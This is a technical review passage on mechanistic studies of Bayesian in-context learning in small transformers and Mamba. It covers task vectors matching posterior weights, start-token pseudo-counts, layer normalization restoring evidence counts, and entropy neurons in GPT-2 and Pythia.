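Suppose the pool contains a fair die, a die that lands on six with probability 1/2 and a die that lands on one with probability 1/2. The two biased dice give each of their other faces a probability of 1/10. Before rescaling, a six multiplies the posterior weights by 1/6, 1/2 and 1/10 respectively, and a roll from two to five multiplies them by 1/6, 1/10 and 1/10. The table follows a typical sequence from the die that favours six.

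| Rolls so far | Fair die | Six-heavy die | One-heavy die | Forecast for a six | Length of the task part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1, a six | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 2, with 1 six | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4, with 2 sixes | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 10, with 5 sixes and 1 one | 0.05 | 0.95 | below 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
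| 20, with 10 sixes and 2 ones | below 0.01 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

The last column assumes that the three task vectors have length 1 and are equally far apart. With equal weights they cancel, so the task part is zero. As evidence accumulates, the task part moves from the centre of the triangle formed by the three vectors to a corner, so its direction represents the favoured task and its length represents the degree of confidence.

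### How well the description fits

Yan and colleagues split the claim into four properties and tested each one at every layer, or at selected layers for regression.

| Property | Measure | Dice | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a long context, task and current token determine the hidden state | Variance left unexplained | 0.4–2.5% | 4.0–8.4% | 0.5–7.1% |
| Their effects simply add | Share of the explained variance due to interaction | At most 1.3% | At most 11.7% | At most 51.2% |
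| In a short context, the state is a weighted average of task vectors plus the other terms | R² of the fit | Close to 1 | Lower in late layers | 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers |
| The weights equal the posterior | Comparison by position | Close | Close | Close |

An R² of 0.60 is weaker evidence than it seems. In the fourth layer of the Markov network, the formula has an R² of 0.90 with the real task vectors. With random vectors of the same length it still has an R² of 0.58, because the token term alone explains much of the variation.

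The weights themselves are better evidence, because in that layer they match the posterior well, though not exactly. The task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at practically every position. The average Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, was 0.11 between the weights and the posterior, against 0.61 with random vectors. A distance of 0.11 is roughly the gap between certainty and a weight of 0.98, or between a 50:50 split and a 65:35 split.

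An average over positions is also a poor measure of how confidence grows. Each transition adds an average of 0.83 nats of evidence for the true chain over another random chain, so the posterior is typically near certainty after about ten of the 192 tokens. Plots by position show the weights following the posterior through this early rise.

The result doesn't depend on labelling the tasks in advance. After accounting for the current token, Yan and colleagues clustered the hidden states without task labels. The clusters matched the three tasks perfectly and gave nearly the same weights.

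### Why the sum breaks down in late layers

The interaction between task and token is negligible in the early layers of the Markov network. It rises to 13% in the fourth layer, 42% in the fifth and 51% in the sixth, but there is no such rise for dice.

The difference comes from what the networks have to predict. If the die is known, the current roll doesn't help predict the next one, but in a Markov chain or in regression the prediction depends on the combination of task and current token. A network can keep task and token as separate terms at first, but it must combine them before the output.

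Yan and colleagues construct two additional blocks that could do this. In the first, the MLP has one neuron for each combination of task and token, with the output

max(0, β of the task + [1 if the token is the current one, otherwise 0] − 1)

If a task has weight 0.7 and the current state is 4, the task's neuron for state 4 outputs 0.7 and its neuron for state 5 outputs 0. Each neuron's output multiplies the matching row of transition probabilities, and the sum of the resulting rows is the Bayesian forecast. The second block approximates the logarithm of the forecast probabilities, so that the softmax returns the forecast.

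The construction proves that the weights contain enough information for Bayesian prediction, but it doesn't show that trained networks use them this way. With six states, it needs 18 neurons for three tasks and 6,144 for 1,024 tasks, while the MLPs in these networks have 512. It also omits layer normalization.

In the first two layers of the trained Markov network, the forecast it eventually outputs explains only 4–5% of the residual stream variance that task and token leave unexplained, but in the last layer it explains 86%. *Beliefs in feedback* describes a similar division in transformers trained on constrained random walks, with one stage that summarizes the context and another that produces the forecast.

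It remains unclear what happens to the task information in the last layers. Yan and colleagues say in one place that only the first of the four properties holds there, and in another that the weights match the posterior even more closely than in the middle layers. Both can be true, because they obtain the weights by projecting the state onto the plane of the triangle, which discards everything outside that plane, including the parts that the formula no longer fits.

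### Setting the weights by hand

To test whether the network uses the weights, Yan and colleagues drew random target weights, replaced the task part of the hidden state with the corresponding point in the triangle, and left the rest unchanged. If later layers use the weights as a posterior, the output should match the three tasks' forecasts mixed according to the target weights.

| Setting | Measure of distance from the intended mixture | Before steering | After steering |
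|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression | Root mean squared error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

So the weights affect the forecast, but steering is imprecise in regression, where the remaining error is more than twice the standard deviation of the label noise.

The Markov network seems to mix the tasks' forecasts rather than respond only to the largest weight. Steering it towards the single most likely task in each target left a divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the full mixture. Most of the improvement thus comes from choosing the right task, but a smaller part comes from mixing in the right proportions, and that part is the evidence for graded confidence. The paper's maps of the triangle support it, because selecting one task fails mainly near the centre, where several tasks matter.

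The corners also have to be in the right places. When Yan and colleagues kept the same plane but swapped two task vectors, the divergence after steering was 0.143. Relabelling all three raised it to 0.198, and with random vectors it was 0.223, almost as high as without steering.

### Three common tasks and many rare ones

A network trained on only three tasks never has to generalize. In further experiments, three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and between 1 and 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%. Test sequences came from the common tasks, the rare tasks or entirely new ones. With 1,024 rare tasks, a dice or Markov network trained on about 375 sequences from each over 30,000 steps, compared with more than a million from each common task.

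Yan and colleagues compared the networks' forecasts with those of the memorizing predictor, which they call Bayesian task retrieval, and the generalizing predictor, which they call extrapolative task learning. As the number of rare tasks grew, the forecasts moved from the memorizing predictor towards the generalizing one, which relies on the statistics of the context, and this shift came earlier in training.

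Adding rare tasks in this way reduces the data for each one, so Yan and colleagues ran two controls on Markov chains. In one, they varied the width of the network. The network switched predictors at every width, but the number of rare tasks at which it switched rose from about 32 at width 32 to 150 at width 128 and 390 at width 512.

The other control increased the rare tasks' total share of the data as their number grew, so that each rare task kept the same amount. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio of the network's distance from the memorizing predictor to its distance from the generalizing one. Negative values mean the network is closer to the memorizing predictor.

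| Rare tasks | Fixed total share of 10% | Fixed data per rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |

When the data per task was fixed, the network stayed closer to the memorizing predictor throughout. Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the transition, and that capacity only changes where it occurs.

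The control supports a role for data per task, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the number of tasks. It can't extend to 1,024 rare tasks, which would need 160% of the training data. The closest run gave 1,024 rare tasks 80% of the data, and the network did switch, with a value of +1.75. Each rare task then had the same share of the data as when 128 rare tasks split 10%, where interpolating in the table gives about −0.3. So at equal data per task, eight times as many tasks moved the network clearly towards generalizing. However, the common tasks' share also fell from 90% to 20%, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

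Nor does more data per task always favour memorizing. Above their threshold, Raventós and colleagues found that it moved regression networks towards ridge regression.

Experiments with higher-order Markov chains suggest that the amount of detail in each task also matters. With eight symbols and 100,000 training steps, the switch came at about 360 rare tasks for order 1, 70 for order 2 and 10 for order 3. Each task has 56 free probabilities at order 1, 448 at order 2 and 3,584 at order 3. The total number of probabilities to memorize at the switch therefore stays between roughly 20,000 and 35,000, while the number of tasks falls 36-fold. Either limited data or limited storage would produce this pattern.

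### Separate directions for familiar and new tasks

Three task vectors that sum to zero lie in a plane, but a six-sided die has five free probabilities. A network that forecasts well for every possible die needs hidden states that vary in at least five independent ways, so they can't all lie in that plane. Yan and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound on the distance from the plane. For three tasks and six-sided dice, the simplified bound in the main text is negative, so it guarantees nothing, but the fuller version in the appendix can be positive.

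The theorem doesn't require the additional directions to be perpendicular to the plane. In the trained networks they nearly are, but this alone is weak evidence, since two random planes in 128 dimensions overlap by only about 1.6%. Yan and colleagues searched for the directions that matter most for forecasts on new Markov chains, without restricting where they could lie, and repeated the search during training. In the middle layers, the overlap with the task plane began at 8–14% and fell to the level of random planes as the network learned to generalize.

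They then interfered with each set of directions separately. For the task plane, they subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the hidden state's component in that plane. For new tasks, they looked for perpendicular directions whose suppression most harmed forecasts on rare tasks, while protecting most of the directions that represent the current token. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, averaged over middle layers, as a percentage of the loss reduction the network originally got from context.

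| Setting | Task plane suppressed: common tasks | Task plane suppressed: new tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: common tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random perpendicular directions reduced performance by no more than 3%. This pattern is a double dissociation, in which each intervention harms one ability and largely spares the other. It rules out the possibility that one kind of task is just more fragile.

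Some values exceed 100% because the intervention subtracts the task part twice, which reverses it. If the first task is certain, the task part is θ₁, so the intervention leaves −θ₁. The three vectors sum to zero, so −θ₁ equals θ₂ + θ₃, and the state points towards the two wrong tasks. The sizes are therefore less informative than the contrast. For regression, the appendix also gives 130–175% for new tasks in the same layers where the main table gives 85%. Repeating the dice and Markov experiments with three new random seeds reproduced the contrast.

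The separation is limited to the middle layers. In the last layer of the Markov network, suppressing the perpendicular directions harmed common tasks (by 113%) more than new ones (by about 65%). In the first layers of the regression network, the same suppression harmed both kinds of task.

For dice, the perpendicular directions encode the current roll in early layers and increasingly the running frequencies of the faces in later ones. In regression, they mainly encode the ridge forecast for the current input, but not the full weight estimate. In the last two layers of the Markov network, the current state and the frequencies of its successors explain most of what the directions encode. In the second layer, these statistics explain almost none of it, yet suppressing the directions there removes all the benefit of context on new tasks. The network evidently builds its forecast from something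 these simple statistics don't capture.

### Brackets that resist a summary

The formula assumes that the task and the current token together determine the hidden state. Yan and colleagues looked for a source where this fails and chose balanced bracket strings, known as Dyck strings, in which every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. Each task is a string of 20 brackets that appear in order at random positions among meaningless tokens.

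The trained network kept the history of such a string instead of compressing it into a natural summary, the number of brackets still open. That number explained 16–42% of the variation in the hidden states, depending on the layer, while the full list of brackets so far explained 96–98%. After seven brackets there are 35 possible lists, and a small classifier identified the right one from the last layer with 98.6% accuracy.

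Yan and colleagues present this as a failure of the usual assumption behind task vectors. The assumption does fail for methods that average hidden states without regard to history, but the result is consistent with Bayesian inference. When the pool contains a limited number of strings, a Bayesian predictor would also need the history, because the count of open brackets doesn't determine exactly which strings remain possible, while the full sequence of brackets so far does.

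One of their measurements is also hard to reconcile with the others. At some positions, the task and the last three brackets reportedly explained almost none of the variation. But the task is the string itself, so the task and the number of brackets planted so far determine the whole history, and the whole history explains about 97% of the variation.

The formula still largely holds for Markov chains with longer memory, up to order 10, if the analysis uses as many recent tokens as the chain does. With eight symbols and order 5, this reduces the unexplained variance from 77% to 2%. However, eight symbols allow 32,768 different windows of five. Unless the analysis used far more than the 1,024 sequences per task of the main tests, most windows would occur at most once, leaving little variance to explain whether or not the formula is right.

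### No switch found

With 1,024 rare tasks, hidden states from common tasks move towards their corners of the triangle as the context grows, while those from new tasks leave the plane. The same network therefore processes the two kinds of sequence differently, although only the context distinguishes them. Park and colleagues' Markov networks, by contrast, seemed to use the same mixture of strategies for familiar and new chains. The training data may explain the difference. In Park and colleagues' experiment, every chain in the pool was equally common, so a network that had memorized the pool gained nothing by keeping another method. Here, a tenth of the training sequences come from tasks too rare to memorize, so the network benefits from having both methods.

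Yan and colleagues don't identify what decides between them. Updating on the context may be enough, without a separate switch, as in the example with three coins. Suppose a Bayesian predictor's prior gives 30% to each of three common dice, one of them fair, and 10% to all other dice together. After 60 rolls with ten of each face, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 in favor of the fair die over an unfamiliar one. If the rolls instead include 30 sixes and six of each other face, the odds are about 12,000 to 1 in favor of the unfamiliar die.

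The paper doesn't compare its networks with this combined predictor. Its generalizing reference gives the common tasks no extra weight, and its memorizing reference covers only tasks in the pool. Comparing the network with the combined predictor on the first few dozen tokens of a new task would show whether the network reduces its reliance on the familiar tasks at the right rate.

The hidden states offer one clue about how such a change could work. On new Markov chains, the observed transitions still predict the hidden state's position within the task plane, with an R² of 0.49 compared with 0.05 for random perpendicular directions. So the network still represents which common tasks the new one resembles, even though its forecast depends mainly on other directions. Some later component must give that resemblance little influence when none of the common tasks fits, but nobody has located it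 yet.

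## The start token and layer normalization as controls on the weight of evidence

Attention produces averages, but the networks described so far also need the number of observations, either to set the prior weight or to turn average evidence into total evidence. Two studies of small transformers point to the start token (a fixed token at the beginning of every sequence) and the final layer normalization as components that could supply this number.

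### Pseudo-counts from attention

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how a start token gives an induction head the correct prior weight. Suppose the current context has occurred *N* times before, in a Markov chain with *V* symbols. The head gives a score *s* to each of the *N* positions that followed those occurrences and a score κ to the start token. All other scores are low enough to ignore. The softmax then gives

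start token's share = e^κ / (e^κ + N e^s)

If κ exceeds *s* by ln(αV), the start token counts as much as αV matches, and its share becomes

αV / (αV + N)

This is the prior weight under a prior with α pseudo-counts per symbol. The start token also has to contribute the prior mean, so its vector gives each symbol the same amount, 1/V. If N_m of the matches were followed by symbol *m*, the head's output for that symbol is

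αV/(αV + N) × 1/V + N/(αV + N) × N_m/N = (N_m + α) / (N + αV)

For α = 1, this is Laplace's rule.

With three symbols, α = 1 and six matches, the start token's score must exceed a match's score by ln 3, or about 1.1. Its share of the attention is then 3/(3 + 6), or one third. The table is for a case in which two thirds of the matches were followed by symbol A, one third by B and none by C.

| Matches | Start token's share | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Forecast for C |
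|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Each new match adds to the softmax total, which lowers the start token's share of attention at exactly the Bayesian rate, so no part of the network has to compute *N*. In the earlier example with ten states, the induction head's average was the same for 3 matches as for 300. A start token with the right score would get about 77% of the attention with 3 matches and about 3% with 300.

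The same arithmetic appears in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), for attention with a learned constant in the softmax denominator. The paper proves that adding e^b to the denominator is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention by the gate

1 / (1 + e^(b − L))

where *L* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. For *N* equal matches and *b* = κ, the gate equals N/(N + αV), the weight on the data. The constant has no vector of its own, however, so it only shrinks the head's output and doesn't mix in a prior mean.

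Large language models often direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments in which a learnable bias in the attention layer took over this role from the first token. It concludes that sinks add a contribution that hardly depends on the input. Pseudo-counts require such a fixed contribution, but its share must also fall in the right proportion as matches accumulate, which these experiments don't test.

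### Borrowing from partial matches

A second mechanism in D'Angelo and colleagues' analysis works without a start token. An order-2 chain with five symbols has 25 possible two-symbol contexts, so a sequence of 64 symbols contains the current context only two or three times on average. Predicting the next symbol from raw frequencies would then give most symbols a probability of zero.

An induction head can also attend to earlier contexts that only partly match. Suppose the context is two symbols long and the head's score rises by β for each symbol that agrees with the current context in the same position. After exponentiation, a full match has weight e^(2β), a one-symbol match has weight e^β, and a complete mismatch has weight 1. If β is very large, the head attends almost entirely to full matches.

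With a smaller β, D'Angelo and colleagues show that the forecast is a mixture of several frequency tables. One uses the full context, others use only one of its two symbols, and the last ignores the context. Their formula gives the full-context table a weight of

N / (N + C),  C = (γK₁ + K₀) / γ²,  γ = e^β − 1

Here *N* is the number of full matches and K₀ is the number of earlier positions considered. K₁ is the number of positions that match on the more recent symbol plus the number that match on the older one, so full matches are counted twice. *C* therefore acts as a total pseudo-count, but one that comes from the sequence itself. For 64 symbols and α = 1, an approximation in the paper gives a recommended β of about 2.0, which makes *C* about 5, the same as αV.

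As the sequence gets longer, the start token's pseudo-counts stay constant, while *C* grows in proportion to the length if β is fixed. With the same β, *C* would be about 84 at 1,024 symbols. The weight on the full-context table would still be only a third, whereas the Bayesian predictor with α = 1 gives it 0.89. To keep *C* at 5, β would have to rise to about 4.4. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their networks only on the last prediction of each sequence, so a network trained at one length needs only one β. A language model predicts at every position, so it would have to sharpen its attention as the context grows.

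### When each mechanism is optimal

Which mechanism is better depends on how the rows of the transition matrix are related. D'Angelo and colleagues used two priors. Under the *independent prior*, each of the 25 rows is a separate draw from the uniform distribution over all possible rows, so what followed other contexts doesn't help predict what follows the current one. The Bayesian forecast adds one pseudo-count per symbol, which the start token can provide exactly. Partial matches can only approximate these pseudo-counts, by averaging over many unrelated rows to get a nearly uniform distribution.

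Under the *hierarchical prior*, each two-symbol row scatters around a parent row for the more recent symbol, and the parent rows scatter around a common base distribution. If the parent row were known, the forecast would be

(N_m + η × parent's probability of m) / (N + η)

The experiments set η to 5, so both priors have 5 pseudo-counts in total and their weight would fall at the same rate. They differ only in their means. Suppose the current context has occurred twice and A followed both times. With uniform pseudo-counts, the forecast for another A is 3/7, or 0.43. If the parent row gives A a probability of 0.6, the forecast is 5/7, or 0.71.

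In practice the network has to estimate the parent row from partial matches, which are other contexts that end in the same symbol. The exact Bayesian forecast then has no simple formula, because it must also account for uncertainty about the parent row.

The same problem arose in older language models, which counted short word sequences. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the frequency tables for contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. Katz back-off uses the longest context that has occurred before and ignores the shorter ones. The induction head lies between the two, since it always mixes the tables but weights them by how many matches the sequence contains. If the full context has never occurred, its table gets no weight, so the prediction depends on the partial matches without any explicit back-off rule. Unlike both older methods, the head also uses contexts that match only in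 the earlier symbol.

### What trained networks learn

D'Angelo and colleagues tested three kinds of two-layer network on order-2 chains with five symbols:

- A hand-built circuit in which nearly every weight is fixed and only β is either set or trained.
- A trained transformer of the same simplified design, which has no MLP and stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream.
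- A standard transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, an MLP, layer normalization and learned embeddings.

Training ran for a million steps of 32 sequences. They measured the KL divergence between each network's forecasts and the true transition probabilities.

| Prior | Start token | Accuracy of the trained networks | Where the second layer attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Close to the Bayesian predictor | Full and partial matches |
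| Independent | Yes | Close to the Bayesian predictor | Full matches and the start token |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Better than every fixed pseudo-count tested | Full and partial matches, despite the start token |

Under the independent prior, predictions from raw frequencies were poor on short sequences. A hand-built circuit that used only exact matches made the same predictions without a start token, but came close to the Bayesian predictor when it had one.

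Under the hierarchical prior, the hand-built circuit has only two trainable numbers, one for the recent symbol and one for the older symbol. It did as well as the fully trained networks, which is good evidence that partial matching is enough to achieve their performance. The networks learned to give more weight to matches on the recent symbol, which makes sense because two contexts that share their recent symbol also share a parent row. It is unclear whether any of the networks reached the Bayesian optimum, because the comparison covers only fixed pseudo-counts. A sampling method like the one Zhu and colleagues used for regression could estimate any remaining gap.

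The standard transformer also learned the circuit's two stages. Its first-layer heads copy the symbols one and two steps back, and its second layer attends to earlier positions according to how well their contexts match. But this evidence comes from experiments with the hierarchical prior, and the cleaner pattern, with attention only to full matches and the start token, comes from the simplified architecture.

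The experiments also made the circuit easier to learn. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the start token's vector at the uniform distribution, so training had to determine how much attention the token gets but not what it contributes. The first layer of the simplified network without a start token began training with heads that copy earlier symbols.

Networks trained with a start token use it, and networks trained without one use a substitute. The hand-built circuit shows that the mechanism can work. Neither result shows that a trained network's forecasts causally depend on the start token's share in the predicted way. A direct test would add ln 2 to the token's score in a trained network, which should double the pseudo-counts. In the example with six matches, this would raise the prior weight from one third to one half.

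### One clue or two

The start token controls how much weight the prior gets relative to all the data combined. Adding up several pieces of evidence about one hidden fact is a different problem, because attention averages them rather than adding them. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studied the smallest version of this problem, with at most two pieces of evidence.

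The hidden fact is a cause with two equally likely values, plus and minus. It has two effects, each of which independently matches the cause with probability *p*. The network receives the cause and its two effects as three symbols in random order, and then a new draw begins. If the effects come first, they are clues to the cause. One clue gives log-odds of

λ = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Two clues that agree give 2λ, and two that disagree give 0.

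| *p* | Log-odds after one clue | Probability of the favoured value | Log-odds after two agreeing clues | Probability of the favoured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.99 |

For *p* = 0.8, each clue multiplies the odds by four, as each toss did for the two-coin predictor.

Each network learned three such systems, one for each value of *p*, each with its own symbols. In one system, training omitted every case in which the cause followed both effects, so the network could predict the cause correctly in those cases only by extending what it had learned from the other two systems. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 networks, 15 for each choice of the system with omitted cases. The networks had two layers with one head each, a 16-dimensional residual stream and 4,051 parameters.

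On the held-out cases, the KL divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast was about ten times the overall average but far below a random baseline's. In the held-out system, the log-odds matched λ after one clue but fell short of 2λ after two agreeing clues.

The networks also learned which symbols matter for predicting the second effect. The first effect is irrelevant once the cause is visible, and changing it altered the forecasts by no more than the networks' usual error. Changing the cause altered them by 0.56 in total variation distance, close to the correct average of 0.60.

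### How normalization restores the count

In these networks, each symbol's embedding, the vector that represents it, has one part for the symbol's role (cause, first effect or second effect) and another for its value (plus or minus). The value part points in roughly the same direction for all three roles. The plus and minus embeddings are further apart in systems with a larger *p*, so the embeddings already reflect how strong each clue is.

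Only one of the two attention layers matters in each network, and its attention depends on position but not on the symbols. When there are two clues, each contributes 0.54 to 0.57 times as much after this layer as it would alone, so the residual stream contains roughly their average. Two agreeing clues therefore leave about the same value part as one clue, and two disagreeing clues cancel. Mohammadpour and Franke call the direction of this value part the belief coordinate, which distinguishes plus, minus and undecided but not one clue from two.

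The role parts contain the missing information. After subtracting their mean, the three role vectors sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third:

(r₁ + r₂)/2 = −r₃/2

If the three vectors are equally long, a second clue halves the role part and leaves the value part unchanged, so the whole vector becomes shorter. The final layer normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the value part.

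For example, suppose that after one clue the role part has length 3 and the value part, at right angles to it, has length 1. The whole vector then has length √10, or 3.16. After two clues, the role part has length 1.5 and the value part still has length 1, so the whole vector has length √3.25, or 1.80. Normalization brings both vectors to the same length, which makes the value part 1.75 times as large after two clues as after one. This factor approaches 2, as Bayes' rule requires, only if the role part is much longer than the value part. In the trained networks, normalization accounted for most of the increase in log-odds from one clue to two, and other components accounted for the rest.

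This also explains the shortfall in the held-out system, where the squared length fell by only 67% as much as in the other two systems. In the example, this smaller drop would reduce the factor from 1.75 to 1.35. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the difference to many small misalignments between the outputs of different components. The mechanism carries over to cases absent from training, but not precisely enough to give the right confidence.

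They describe the network as counting the evidence, though it never has to count past two. The method also depends on roles that cancel, which a sequence of coin tosses doesn't have. To handle more observations, some other part of the stream would have to shrink as they accumulate. The start token's contribution could do this, because its share of attention falls with each match. As long as that contribution makes up most of the vector's length, dividing by the length would turn the average evidence back into the sum that Bayes' rule needs. Neither study tests this combination.

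Layer normalization also affects confidence in larger models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models without it still predict text well but become overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Entropy neurons, which also act through layer normalization, lost most of their effect.

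### Changing the belief directly

Mohammadpour and Franke first located the relevant attention layer by replacing each layer's output with its output on a sequence that ended in a different symbol. The first layer carried the difference in 31 networks and the second in 14, and in each network the other layer carried almost nothing. The path that bypasses attention accounted for 0.469 of the resulting change in the logits, and this path and the one through attention together accounted for all of it.

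They then pushed the residual stream along the belief coordinate and measured two forecasts, one for the cause and one for the effect that had not yet appeared. Bayes' rule links them:

P(effect plus) − P(effect minus) = (2p − 1) × [ P(cause plus) − P(cause minus) ]

With *p* = 0.8 and one clue for plus, the probability of being plus is 0.80 for the cause and 0.68 for the other effect. Adding the equivalent of one more clue should raise these to 0.94 and 0.76. In the trained networks, each added unit shifted the cause's log-odds by slightly less than λ, and the forecast for the other effect changed with it about as the formula predicts. The fit was best for *p* = 0.9.

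This joint change is strong evidence that the direction represents a belief about the cause, because a direction that only favoured one output symbol would not have changed the forecast for the other effect.

The same push had a larger effect after two clues than after one, by almost exactly the factor expected from normalization. But a fixed vector added to the stream comes out larger whenever the later division is by a smaller number, so the agreement mainly shows that the layers in between don't interfere. A stronger test would keep the divisor at its one-clue value when the network has two agreeing clues. If normalization supplies the count, the log-odds should then drop from 2λ most of the way to λ. Mohammadpour and Franke report no such experiment, so their causal evidence is stronger for the belief direction than for the normalization step.

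### Mamba adds before it divides

Attention makes counts hard to recover because it produces averages. Mamba, the recurrent architecture in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, can keep sums. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba on binary Markov chains of orders 1 to 4, with a new random transition matrix for every sequence. A single Mamba layer closely matched Laplace's rule, the exact Bayesian forecast in this setting. A one-layer transformer failed, and a two-layer transformer came close but was less accurate.

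Mamba updates an internal state at every symbol:

new state = a × old state + contribution of the latest symbols

In a simplified version of the network, training brought the decay factor *a* to almost exactly 1, so the state accumulates transition counts. The network reads out the counts for the current symbol and adds a constant to each, which converged during training to 1, the correct pseudo-count. Dividing by the total then gives Laplace's rule, and because this division comes last, the number of observations is never lost.

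To count transitions, a network needs at least two neighbouring symbols in each update. The sequences 010101 and 000111 contain the same symbols, but Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 1/4 after the first and 3/4 after the second. Mamba gets neighbouring symbols from a convolution, a weighted sum over a short window of recent positions. Without the convolution, a one-layer Mamba failed at every width tested, up to 1,000 dimensions. Adding a second layer fixed this, and adding convolution to a one-layer transformer let it solve the task too. These experiments show that the network needs access to neighbouring symbols. Bondaschi and colleagues also proved that the simplified network can represent the pseudo-count and measured the trained weights, but they did not change this constant in a trained network to see whether the forecasts follow.

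Bondaschi and colleagues also trained Mamba only on chains whose transition probabilities lay between 0 and 0.5, then tested it on chains with probabilities between 0.5 and 1. Its forecast differed from that of Laplace's rule by 0.378 at the first position, 0.098 at position 50, 0.007 at position 100 and 0.001 at position 300. They attribute this to Laplace's rule being nearly optimal on long sequences whatever the prior. That explains why the rule works on the new chains, but not why the network uses it. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior would never give these transitions a probability above 0.5, however long the sequence. The network had evidently learned a counting rule that works outside its training prior, much like the regression networks that behaved like ridge regression.

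The running sum requires a state that holds a separate count for every context. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that the size of this state must grow at least in proportion to 2^k for binary chains of order *k*. A transformer needs far less width because it can look back at the whole sequence.

The decay factor also lets Mamba discard old evidence. In another experiment, the transition matrix changed on average once every 100 symbols, and a special symbol marked each change. The trained network set the factor to 0 at each marker and kept it at 1 elsewhere, so its counts restarted with every new matrix.

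## Pretrained language models: confidence neurons and beliefs about the task

Researchers have no exact Bayesian forecast to compare with the predictions of models trained on ordinary text, so they look for parts that resemble those in the small networks, such as components that adjust confidence and directions that represent the current task. Finding such parts is easier than showing that they weigh the evidence correctly.

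### Neurons that lower confidence

Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 that have large output weights but barely change any token's logit relative to the others. They named these *entropy neurons*. Weight decay should have shrunk the weights unless the neurons did something useful, and Stolfo and colleagues worked out what they do.

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns a 768-dimensional residual stream into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions in the stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. For roughly the last dozen directions, the amplification drops almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an *effective null space*, and they found that entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. What the neurons write there has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it makes the residual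 stream vector longer, so the final layer normalization divides the whole vector by a larger number.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a vector of length 17.3 in the null space, at right angles to the rest, doubles the length to 20 and halves every logit. The probabilities become 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193, in the same order.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, once letting the normalization's divisor change in response and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, both versions changed the loss by about the same amount. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect on the loss. Normalization accounts for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so in some models these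 neurons must also act in another way.

Stolfo and colleagues connected entropy neurons with induction heads, which find repeated text, in an experiment on repeated 100-token passages. The repetition makes the second copy highly predictable. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation during the second copy from rising above its average in the first, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting confidence. They then forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, and the neuron's activation dropped close to its level before the repetition. The induction heads therefore help activate a neuron that limits the model's confidence in the repeated text.

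On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. This hedging is useful, but the experiment can't show that the neuron adds the right amount of uncertainty, because it doesn't compare that amount with how often repetitions break off in the training text.

### Neurons that follow word frequencies

Without any context, the best forecast of the next token is the frequency of each token in the training text, called the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in Pythia 410M, whose training text, the Pile, is public. They found that the model's high-entropy forecasts are closer to the unigram distribution than its low-entropy ones.

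They also found *token-frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. Replacing such a neuron's activation with its average changed the distance between the model's output distribution and the unigram distribution. Much of this replacement's effect on loss disappeared when they held the logits fixed along the frequency direction. Similar neurons exist in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

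When the activation of one of these neurons rises, the model's prediction moves closer to the word frequencies, but it unexpectedly does so by suppressing common words. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common words even more often than they occur, so making them less likely brings the prediction closer to the frequencies.

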